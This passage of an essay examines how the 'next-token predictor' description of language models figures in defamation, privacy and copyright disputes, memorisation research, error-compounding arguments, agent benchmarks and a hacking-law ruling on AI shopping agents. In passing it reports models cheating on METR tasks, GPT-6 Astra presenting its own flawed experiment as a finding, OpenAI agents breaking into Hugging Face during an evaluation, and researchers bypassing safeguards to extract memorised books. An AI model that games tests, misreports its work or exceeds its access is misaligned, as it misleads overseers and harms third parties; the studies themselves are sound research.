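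The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, uses the premise to argue for more liability. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) write in *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone* that language models calculate the most plausible next word and cannot understand or intend anything. They object to headlines in which chatbots "lie" or "encourage", because this wording makes the program seem responsible and draws attention away from the developer. They want people to call chatbots products, and EPIC has published a model bill that would make developers liable for the harm their products cause. Miers used much the same description in 2023 to argue that OpenAI should be immune.

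Their advice about wording is useful. They cite Grok, which gave users inconsistent explanations for its suspension from X before Elon Musk wrote that it didn't know the reason. They warn that a chatbot's account of its own failures is only text resembling such accounts. Six months later, Starbuck's case showed why a court might need that warning.

Other parts of the essay are weaker. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji call fabrication inevitable because models combine likely words without understanding them, which overlooks how widely fabrication rates differ between products. They also deny that models can act as agents in any meaningful way, which was already hard to defend in January 2026. Their case for liability doesn't need either claim. A car is a product whether its software is crude or sophisticated, and its manufacturer may be liable for a defect either way. If developers were liable only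 because their models understood nothing, a company could try to escape liability by proving that its newest model did understand, even though the person the model had falsely accused would be no better off.

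## Privacy and copyright: the claim that models store only statistics

Defamation cases concern what a chatbot has written, but a company can also break privacy or copyright law by what it stores. It therefore matters whether a model's weights contain personal details or pieces of other people's books. Several AI companies and regulators said that weights contain neither, because a model holds only tokens and the probabilities that connect them. Researchers can test this claim more directly than most conclusions people draw from next-token prediction, by checking whether a model can reproduce its training text.

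### Hamburg's three theses

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over personal data, which means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. They can ask what an organisation holds about them, have errors corrected and sometimes have data deleted. In July 2024 the data protection authority of Hamburg, known as HmbBfDI, published a discussion paper on how these rights apply to language models, *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024). It put forward three theses:

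1. Storing a language model does not count as processing personal data, because the model contains none.
2. The rights to access, correct and delete data therefore do not apply to the model itself. They do apply to the input and output of the system around it, such as a chatbot.
3. Developers must obey the GDPR when they train a model on personal data, but a breach at that stage does not make later use of the model unlawful.

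A model receives the German sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied") as the tokens M, ia, Mü, ller, hat, gel, ogen and a full stop. HmbBfDI points out that the model does not store the name as a unit. Its weights only make "ller" more likely than "he" after "Mü" in some contexts ("Mühe" means effort), which the authority considers a fact about German rather than about a person. It contrasts these fragments with IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers, which the EU's Court of Justice has treated as personal data because they can be linked to a person. Denmark's authority had taken a similar view in October 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report containing only aggregate results.

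Suppose a city office runs a chatbot on its own server, and the chatbot tells a resident something false about himself. Under the Hamburg theses, he could demand that the office correct or delete the output, but not that it change the weights. The office would have no data protection duties merely for storing the model, and could keep using it even if the developer had trained it unlawfully. HmbBfDI still advised operators to use filters and other safeguards against the extraction of training data.

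The paper is evidence of the strongest grade that the autocomplete framing had influence, although a discussion paper binds nobody.

The token argument would also imply that a telephone directory contains no personal data, since its letters and digits mean nothing individually. Their order is what makes them personal data, and a model's weights likewise determine which tokens are likely to follow others. The pairing of "Mü" and "ller" reveals nothing about Mia Müller, but a model that completes "Mia Müller was born on" with her real birthday has retained more than a spelling pattern.

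HmbBfDI also rejects a comparison with encryption, because no key can restore the whole training text from a model. That is correct, but Mia's rights concern only the data about her. A compressed photograph can't be restored exactly either, and it still shows a face. The authority adds that nobody can adjust particular weights without risking the whole model. It cites an experiment in which Anthropic strengthened a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature until its chatbot talked about little else. The experiment shows how clumsy such changes could be in 2024. But researchers also found a pattern for one particular bridge inside the network, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that training leaves only general patterns.

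### A birthday that OpenAI would not correct

Three months before the Hamburg paper, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint that shows what the second thesis means in practice. ChatGPT repeatedly gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure, a typical error for a fact that was rare or missing in the training text. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI refused to correct or delete the date because it had no way to. It could block answers to prompts containing the person's name, but only by blocking everything about him. Max Schrems, a well-known privacy campaigner, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the public figure. The group asked the Austrian authority to investigate OpenAI, order it to answer Schrems's request for his data, and fine it.

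The complaint also relied on next-word prediction. It quoted OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT responds by "predicting the next most likely words", and noyb concluded that a system that cannot guarantee accuracy must not generate data about individuals. Hamburg used much the same description to conclude that a model contains nothing to correct. Both positions give Schrems a claim over the output. But a chatbot generates each new answer from the same weights, so correcting one answer does not correct the next. If his right covers only the output, its usefulness depends on OpenAI's filter, which the company said could block either everything about him or nothing.

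A second complaint, from March 2025, concerned Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who had asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons and received a 21-year sentence. The story was false, but the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* reports that it correctly gave the number and sex of his children and his home town. HmbBfDI had warned that output can match real data by coincidence. Coincidence could explain the details about the children, but it is a less likely explanation for the home town, which ChatGPT may have found by searching the web.

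### How researchers test for memorisation

A model has memorised a passage if it can reproduce the passage from its weights alone. Researchers measure this in two main ways. They can give the model the start of a passage from its training text and compare its continuation with the original, or have the model generate a lot of text and search the training data for matches. They count only long matches, because short ones occur by chance.

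Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) used the first approach in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They divided books into overlapping passages of 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each, and calculated the probability that it would produce the other 50 exactly. For Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, a model with 70 billion weights, this probability was above one half for 42 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel. For an earlier Llama model of similar size, the figure was 4.4 per cent. For *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous novel by Richard Kadrey, the figure for Llama 3.1 was 0.13 per cent.

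The threshold of one half is very demanding for a 50-token passage. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a model that gave each correct token a probability of 0.7 would reproduce all 50 about once in 56 million attempts. To reach one half, it must give the correct tokens an average probability of about 0.986. If a model does this for page after page, its weights amount to a copy of those pages, even though they are still statistics and the model is still a next-token predictor.

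Models memorise personal details as well. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues examined 1,800 GPT-2 outputs that seemed likely to be memorised and confirmed that 604 came from its training text. Of these, 46 named individuals in text that was not from news stories, and 32 contained contact details. Some of the passages appeared in only one training document. Hamburg's paper cited this study but described memorisation as a problem with fine-tuned models, although GPT-2 had not been fine-tuned.

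HmbBfDI had a better argument based on EU case law, under which information counts as personal data only if someone could identify the person lawfully and without disproportionate cost or labour. Extraction takes expertise, and deliberately defeating a safeguard might be illegal in Germany. A 2023 study by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues had extracted more than 10,000 passages from ChatGPT for about $200 in queries, but HmbBfDI replied that this figure left out the experts' time and the work of comparing the output with nine terabytes of text. That reply is fair when the aim is to prove where a passage came from, but a person who receives a stranger's telephone number can ring it without knowing whether it was in the training data.

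*Extracting books from production language models*, published by Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues in January 2026, tested commercial products. The researchers obtained 76.8 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel, nearly word for word, from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3 per cent from Grok 3, without bypassing either model's safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 95.8 per cent once they had bypassed its safeguards, and GPT-4.1 refused to continue after 4 per cent. Safeguards can therefore keep a memorised text from users while it remains in the weights. All four models date from 2025, so these figures don't show how much text current models would reproduce.

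Harry Potter is an extreme case, since fans have quoted it widely online. An earlier study, *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), estimated that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, had memorised at least 1 per cent of its training text. It also found that larger models memorise more, and that models memorise more of the passages that are repeated many times in their training text.

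File size also limits how much text a model can store. At two bytes per weight, Llama 3.1 70B takes up about 140 gigabytes. Meta trained it on roughly 15 trillion tokens, or about 60 terabytes of text at four bytes per token. Nobody can compress ordinary text more than 400-fold without losing most of it, so the weights cannot contain most of the training text word for word. The claim that models store only statistics is right about most of the text but wrong about some passages, and a general description of the network doesn't reveal which ones.

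### The European test for anonymity

Ireland's data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the national authorities, whether a finished model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*, issued in December 2024, the EDPB rejected a general yes or no. It said that training data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters in mathematical form and that someone may be able to extract it, so authorities must assess each model separately.

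A model counts as anonymous only if two likelihoods are both insignificant:

1. that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training text directly from the model;
2. that someone could obtain such data by querying the model, whether on purpose or by accident.

Authorities must consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The developer must supply the evidence, for example by documenting how it limited the personal data it collected and how well the model withstood attacks.

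The EDPB also answered Hamburg's point about tokens, saying that information can relate to a person even if only a machine can read it, and that a model's statistical relationships may yield personal data that is "accurate or inaccurate". On that reading, the wrong birthday given for Schrems is also personal data.

The EDPB accepts only part of Hamburg's third thesis. It agrees that unlawful training should not affect a model's later use if the model really is anonymous. If the model retains personal data, authorities have to examine the consequences case by case, and should consider whether a company that deploys someone else's model checked how the developer obtained the data.

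This test is better than Hamburg's because it depends on what personal data people can get out of a particular model, but it is hard to apply. The EDPB set no figure for "insignificant", and a failed attempt at extraction may only mean that the testers didn't try the right method. The second condition would also be hard to meet for assistants that answer questions about living politicians from memory.

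The Hamburg authority may since have dropped its earlier view. Pesch (2025), citing two independent sources, reports that it did so expressly at a court hearing in Cologne about Meta's use of personal data for training. This evidence is second-hand, but it fits the direction the EDPB had taken.

### What AI companies told the US Copyright Office

AI companies made a similar argument about copyright. When the US Copyright Office asked for comments in 2023, OpenAI wrote that "models do not store copies of the information that they learn from". Google also told the Office that the model contains no copy of the training data. The claim was legally important because, if a finished model does contain copies, anyone who duplicates or distributes it may be copying the works again. That would be in addition to the copying developers do when they assemble training data, which a court may or may not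 excuse as fair use.

In January 2024, OpenAI called regurgitation, the word-for-word output of training text, "a rare bug" that it was working to eliminate. That statement is in tension with its earlier comment, because a model can't regurgitate a long article unless it has retained the article in some form.

The Copyright Office replied in May 2025, in a pre-publication version of its report on generative AI training, that copying or distributing a model's weights may infringe copyright if the model has retained or memorised a substantial amount of a work's protected expression. It did not treat all weights as copies. The Office's opinion does not bind American courts.

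### Lyrics in Munich and photographs in London

Two European courts ruled on the question within a week of each other in November 2025. In Munich, GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer". The legal directory Chambers reports that OpenAI argued that GPT-4 and GPT-4o reflect statistical patterns and do not store specific texts. But simple prompts had returned large parts of the lyrics verbatim, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025).

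The Munich judges compared these outputs with the lyrics in the training data and ruled out chance because the lyrics were too long and complex. They concluded that the weights contained the lyrics in a reproducible form. EU law covers copying by any means and in any form, so it made no difference that the lyrics existed as "mere probability values", according to PwC's German summary of the judgment, *LG München*. The judges also held that the EU's exception for text and data mining, which allows automated analysis of works, covered the copies OpenAI made to prepare its training data but not memorisation in the model (Meese 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*).

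According to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany. It dismissed a separate claim that ChatGPT had harmed the songwriters by attributing altered lyrics to them. The model had evidently memorised some lines but got others wrong.

The London case concerned Stable Diffusion, which generates images rather than predicting the next word. Getty Images, a photo agency, argued that Stability AI, the model's maker, had brought an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs into the United Kingdom by distributing the model there. The High Court judge Joanna Smith (2025) rejected the claim. She wrote that the weights "are purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt" (quoted by the law firm Wiggin, 2025).

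| | GEMA v. OpenAI | Getty Images v. Stability AI |
|---|---|---|
| System | Language models GPT-4 and GPT-4o | Image generator Stable Diffusion |
| Works | Lyrics of nine songs | Photographs |
| Dispute about storage | GEMA said the weights held the lyrics, and the outputs supported it | Getty did not claim that the weights held its photographs |
| Ruling | The memorised lyrics in the weights are copies | The weights are not an infringing copy |

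The rulings conflict less than their results suggest. Getty accepted at trial that the weights held no copies, and Adde (2026), in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, notes that the evidence showed none. Getty argued that the model was an infringing copy because training it in Britain would have involved unlawful copying. Smith held that this was not enough if the model had never contained a copy. She did not have to decide what would follow if someone could recover a photograph from the model.

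That can happen with image models, though rarely. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Carlini, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) tested an early version of Stable Diffusion on 350,000 of its most duplicated training images and found about 100 near-copies. Smith's sentence about patterns and features therefore accurately describes how the model treats nearly all its training images, but it would be a poor rule for the few that the model can nearly copy.

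Neither ruling is final. OpenAI has appealed to the Higher Regional Court in Munich. Smith gave Getty permission to appeal in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* because the meaning of "infringing copy" was a new point on which "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ". Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* previewed the Court of Appeal hearing in 2026.

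GEMA won again in Munich in July 2026, this time against the music generator Suno, over six songs including "Daddy Cool" and "Mambo No. 5". Rhein-Zeitung's *Gericht stärkt Urheberrechte gegen KI-Musikfirma Suno* (2026) reported that whether the system stores the songs was a central question in this case too. Suno denied copying the works directly but admitted using "Forever Young" during development. *GEMA gewinnt gegen Suno* (2026) reported that this judgment was not yet final either.

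### Answers drawn from the live web

The EU's Court of Justice could settle the question for all member states in *Like Company v. Google*, its first case on generative AI, but may not need to. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news sites, says Google trained its Gemini models on its articles and reproduced them in chatbot answers in 2023 and 2024. A Hungarian court referred four questions to the Court of Justice, two about training and two about the answers.

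On 3 November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the Court, recommended that it decline to answer the questions about training. There was no evidence that Google had used these articles to train Gemini. The publishers' right covers "online use" of a press publication, and in his view training is not such a use. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) still discusses training and the trained model at length, but describes some of his views on these hypothetical matters as provisional.

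The Advocate General advised the Court of Justice of the European Union to rule on Gemini's answers. Gemini can retrieve news articles from the web while responding to a user, and *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026) says that reusing them in this way may infringe the publishers' right in some circumstances. The opinion does not bind the judges, who had not yet ruled when EconoTimes reported it in *EU Court Adviser Says Gemini Answers May Breach Press Publishers' Rights* (2026). The case was still pending in mid-November, when Schrepel criticised the opinion's economic assumptions in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (2026).

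The claim that models store only statistics is largely irrelevant to a chatbot that searches the web. If Gemini retrieves an article and repeats most of it, the words come from the publisher's page, so a model whose weights contained only general patterns of language could produce the same answer.

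## Compounding errors, tool use and agents

A chatbot that searches the web depends less on what its weights contain, and it can check a draft answer against an outside source. The best-known mathematical argument against language models leaves out such checks. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, presented it in March 2023 at a debate on whether language models need senses to understand the world. He argued that a program that writes one token at a time must drift into error, and that the problem grows rapidly as the answer gets longer.

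### The drift argument

Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, regardless of what came before, and that no later token can bring it back. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ.

If each token has an independent 1 per cent chance of making the answer wrong, an answer of 100 tokens is correct about 37 per cent of the time and an answer of 1,000 tokens about 0.004 per cent of the time. LeCun accepted that training can reduce the error rate, but maintained that developers could not eliminate the problem without giving up token-by-token generation, according to a copy of his post on the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*. In slides for a seminar at New York University, he concluded that language models "cannot be made factual, non-toxic, etc.", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive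 LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

If a check on each token catches 99 per cent of errors and the model corrects every error caught, the effective error rate falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000.

| Length of answer | Correct without checking | Correct with checking |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 37% | 99% |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.004% | 90% |
| 10,000 tokens | practically 0 | 37% |

Checking helps a great deal at 1,000 tokens, but it only delays the decline, because the 1 per cent of errors it misses are still permanent. If the model can repair an error at any later point, the result is very different. Suppose a correct draft has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong at each step, and a faulty draft has a 10 per cent chance of being fixed. Over a long task, the chance that the draft is correct settles at 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01), or about 91 per cent.

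Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions whether it describes the systems people use. A model that writes "17 × 6 = 112" can correct this to 102 on the next line. Every symbol in a computer program needs to be right, but only in the final version the model submits.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful. If 100 answers of 1,000 tokens each contained 1,000 wrong tokens in total, e would average 1 per cent. Almost every answer would contain an error if the errors fell independently, but 90 would be entirely correct if the errors all fell in ten answers on subjects the model handles badly. Real errors do cluster, as Google's researchers found when they asked models the same easy questions repeatedly. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) reports in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun conceded in a 2024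 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman that independence was a strong assumption. Fridman asked in reply whether a model's training might pull it back towards the truth.

### The object on the table

LeCun had made a more specific prediction on the Lex Fridman Podcast in January 2022. He said that even a distant successor, which he called "GPT-5000", would never learn from text that pushing a table also moves an object sitting on it. He believed that no text explains this, because everyone already knows it.

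Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, noted in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that GPT-4 handled such questions easily about a year later. GPT-4 had also learned from images, so its success doesn't strictly refute a claim about text. But the claim was weak anyway, because although few books explain that objects on a table move with it, many describe a waiter carrying a tray of glasses, or cups sliding about on a ship. A network can improve its predictions by learning what these passages have in common.

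A correct answer to LeCun's question is limited evidence too, because his example became famous and later models may have been trained on text about it. It is also little evidence of whether a model could guide a robot that has to push a real table. The best models of November 2026 still misread simple photographs, which supports LeCun's broader view that language conveys some physical facts poorly.

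### Adding loops, memory and feedback

While LeCun was making these arguments, other researchers were connecting language models to programs that could supply new information. In December 2021, OpenAI published WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could search the web, follow links, scroll and save quotations by writing text commands. OpenAI trained it on demonstrations by people doing the same research and then on human ratings of its answers. Raters preferred the best version's answers to the demonstrators' answers 56 per cent of the time.

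In October 2022, researchers at Princeton and Google described ReAct, a method that needed no retraining. A prompt with one or two examples taught the model to alternate between writing a thought, taking an action and reading the resulting observation. In a text game about household chores, the model might write that it needed to find a mug, then write "go to cabinet 1", receive a description of an empty cabinet and try the next one. ReAct completed 71 per cent of the chores in its best trial, compared with 45 per cent for the best trial of a version that wrote actions without thoughts.

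Toolformer, which Meta's researchers published in February 2023, learned when to call other programs through next-token prediction, the objective that supposedly confined a model to its own guesses. The researchers had a model insert possible calls to a calculator, a search engine and other tools into ordinary text. They ran each call and kept it only if the result made the following tokens easier to predict. In a sentence about 400 of 1,400 people passing a test, for example, the result of dividing the two numbers helps to predict "29%". They then trained the model on the text with the useful calls included.

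OpenAI announced plugins for ChatGPT on 23 March 2023, including a web browser and a tool for running code. A week later the developer Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT, which ran GPT-4 in a loop. The user set a goal, and GPT-4 divided it into tasks, searched the web, saved notes to files and chose what to do next. AutoGPT became extremely popular on the code-sharing site GitHub, but it often repeated steps or strayed from the goal, and users paid for every call to the model whether or not AutoGPT finished the task.

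AutoGPT is the best practical evidence for LeCun's argument. It had the repetition and memory that a forward pass lacks, but its errors still accumulated because GPT-4 often failed to recognise that a step had gone wrong. Even when a tool returns an error message, the model has to work out the cause before the message can help.

### Repairing real software

In October 2023, researchers led by a group at Princeton introduced SWE-bench, which measures whether models can fix faults in real programs. They collected 2,294 problems from 12 popular Python projects. The model receives the project's code and a user's description of a fault, and must produce a change that fixes it. The researchers then run tests that the model has not seen, including ones that failed before the original programmers' repair and passed after it.

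The best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96 per cent of the problems. It received a selection of files and wrote its repair in one go, without running any code. In 2024 the Princeton group built SWE-agent, which let a model open files, edit them, run tests and read the results. With the same weights, GPT-4 Turbo solved 1.31 per cent of the problems using the original method and 12.47 per cent using SWE-agent, so the difference came from the loop of actions and feedback that SWE-agent added.

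Training then improved the models' use of that loop. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 80.9 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that programmers had checked for fairness. Developers have since turned to a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro. The best models solved about 23 per cent of its problems when it appeared in September 2025. Claude Fable 5 solved 80.3 per cent in June 2026, compared with 58.6 per cent for GPT-5.5 Pro, according to LeoDex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5*.

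Solving one of these problems can take tens of thousands of tokens. At an error rate of 1 per cent per token, LeCun's formula would put the chance of success at effectively zero. However, the problems suit the models in one way, because a program can be run and tested at every stage. Code that passes the tests may also be hard to read or maintain, so a project's maintainers might not accept it.

### How long a task can be

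METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. The model itself may take much less time.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* describes how METR obtained the figures. METR paid experts to attempt each task within eight hours, with bonuses for speed or success, and took the geometric mean of the successful experts' times. Twelve models released between 2019 and 2025 then attempted the same tasks without a time limit.

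METR fits a curve to each model's results. In simplified form, the probability that a model with horizon h completes a task that takes people time t is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where β determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. If h is eight hours and β is 1, the model completes two-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time and 32-hour tasks 20 per cent of the time. A horizon of eight hours therefore doesn't mean that anyone can safely hand over a day's work.

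GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 50 minutes and o3 nearly two hours. The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newest results, which used longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months. The two figures are consistent, since going from 50 minutes to 40 hours takes between five and six doublings, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-6 Astra were released about 19 months apart.

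LeCun's formula implies that the chance of a correct answer has a half-life. At an error rate of 1 per cent per token, it halves every 69 tokens. Toby Ord suggested in a 2025 essay that METR's early results roughly fitted this pattern, with each model facing a constant risk of failure for every minute a task would take a human. If so, LeCun was right that success declines with length. But his formula doesn't determine how long the half-life should be, and in six years it grew from seconds to most of an hour.

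The time horizons are much less precise than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis. The horizons rose by 28 to 47 per cent when the analysis included failed human attempts, and they could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3 if the human task times were wrong by as much as individual people's times differ.

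The same proportional increase in task length can also mean very different increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 26 AI systems and 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for the models. Some of the trend's early doublings therefore represent little progress, since going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

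METR was also running out of long tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledged that the original tasks had mostly taken people eight hours or less, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* counts only 5 of 228 that took 16 hours or longer. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon depended heavily on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. It was about 11 hours if they counted as failures, 71 hours if they were left out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR did not regard any of these figures as robust.

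### Work without an automatic check

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people often share METR's chart as evidence that AI may soon replace many office workers. Most of the tasks behind the chart have answers that a program can check. METR's newest tests include some that depend on judgement, and the models did much worse on them. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR (2026) had earlier described Claude Mythos 5.2 as a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

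Epoch AI, the group that runs FrontierMath, tested six models on tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). The models had to gather the background information and use the tools themselves. Epoch scored the results against the requirements it would apply to an employee, where 100 per cent means that it could hand over the task. The highest-scoring models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent.

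Hong and colleagues call this result "still a failed task", because Epoch would have rejected or revised every output if an employee had submitted it. The figure also does not mean that 65 per cent of the work is done, since the models may have met the easier requirements. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphics and still produced a cluttered chart where Epoch's designer had drawn a simple one.

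GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. This closely matches the problem LeCun described, in which a model makes an early error, fails to detect it and builds on it. A programmer's test would have caught a broken function, but this task had no check that would have exposed the faulty experiment.

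Newer models did no better at meeting the full standard. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that none of six models met Epoch's employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's general index of AI ability. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research, models relied on their first attempts, reused existing ideas and preferred their own output to better work by people. Having a model with that preference check its own drafts may not help much.

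The choice of tasks limits Epoch's finding. Epoch had removed a basic charting task from the October set because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. A set that drops tasks once models can do them will always make models look unready. Epoch is also one small research organisation with its own house style. Even so, these are real tasks with a realistic standard, and strong scores on SWE-bench and METR's chart would have led many people to expect better results.

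Figures from inside AI companies support the same conclusion. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the companies' data on their own research work with horizons estimated from general test scores. For tasks that a model completes 80 per cent of the time, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The gap shows how badly a horizon for tidy, checkable tasks can predict performance on ordinary research. It doesn't show that METR measured its tasks wrongly, because Naam compared the companies' figures with extrapolations rather than with METR's own measurements.

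### Whether a text predictor can act

Some people have concluded that a language model cannot act or pursue a goal because it works by predicting the next token. According to The Decoder, LeCun thinks stories of AI developing its own goals and deceiving people are exaggerated. In his view, danger arises only if systems become autonomous, and language models cannot truly plan. Lawyers at the Electronic Privacy Information Center likewise denied in January 2026 that models can act as agents in any meaningful way.

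A language model outputs only text, but text has effects when software carries it out as a command, as with a bank transfer order. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that fills in online forms, updates customer records and installs software. The model scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7 per cent at about 75 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

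In a practical sense, a system pursues a goal if it tries another way when the first one fails and stops when it has succeeded. An agent that runs a test, finds that its repair didn't work and changes the code again meets that description. We can say this without settling whether the agent wants anything, just as we can say that a chess program is attacking the queen without settling whether it wants to win. The user usually supplies the goal, but the agent chooses many of the steps, and the user may not have foreseen them. In July 2026, during a security evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

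LeCun's view that danger depends on autonomy still seems reasonable. His claim that language models cannot plan has become much harder to defend, given how they now perform on planning tests and on tasks that take people days. Even if the network inside an agent only predicts, companies deploy the whole agent, and any harm comes from what the agent does.

### Who accesses a website

An American court has considered who is legally acting when an agent carries out a user's instructions. The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, whose assistant can log into a user's Amazon account and buy things. Amazon tried to block the assistant and demanded that Perplexity stop, then sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction in March 2026, but the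 Ninth Circuit overturned it on 4 August (Everything-PR, *Ninth Circuit Sides With Perplexity Over Amazon*, 2026).

The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation. The judges took "whoever" to mean a person or an organisation such as a company. They wrote that "however advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool, not a person" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). That left Perplexity and the user, and the judges decided that the user was the one accessing Amazon.

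This conclusion depended on how Comet works. The assistant runs on the user's computer, takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating Amazon's site. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the judges' remark that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently", because it needs the user's directions and Perplexity's instructions. The judges said that receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not, by themselves, amount to entering Amazon's computers, though their remark could equally support treating Perplexity as a participant.

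The judges were also worried about criminal liability. If Perplexity had broken the hacking law, its users might have helped it do so, and the judges doubted that Congress meant to make criminals of people who use an assistant to shop.

Like the autocomplete framing, the ruling treats an AI system as a mere tool, but for quite different reasons. The judges relied on the wording of a statute and the route that data took between computers. The phrase "however advanced" means that the assistant's ability did not matter here, so better planning or reasoning would not have made it a "whoever". The judges added that the legal understanding of agents would change as the technology became more sophisticated, and that they were ruling only on the technology described in the case.

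Courts may therefore rule differently on other agents. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that the decision leaves open what would happen with a different technical design, and Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) warns that agents that don't work through the user's computer carry more risk. Two assistants could follow the same instruction and buy the same goods, but only the company whose servers contacted the shop directly might face a strong hacking claim. Eric Goldman, commenting in McCarthy's article, expects courts to look closely at what providers do for their users. He warns that a provider could become the legally responsible party by crossing a line that nobody has yet defined.

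Amazon asked the full court to reconsider the ruling, arguing that it had "degraded website owners' ability" to set terms for AI agents entering their secure systems (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). The Software & Information Industry Association supported Amazon and complained of "profound uncertainty" about when an operator is responsible for an agent's actions (MLex, *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI*, 2026). On 10 September, the court refused to rehear the case.

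The judges expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, for example if its assistant caused damage. They also said Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* points out that this could expose users to civil claims, because the court has now identified them as the ones gaining access. It also notes that a company testing its own agents differs from Perplexity because no customer stands between the company and what the agents do. A hacking claim against such a company would still require proof that someone intended the access, which is difficult if no person chose the target.

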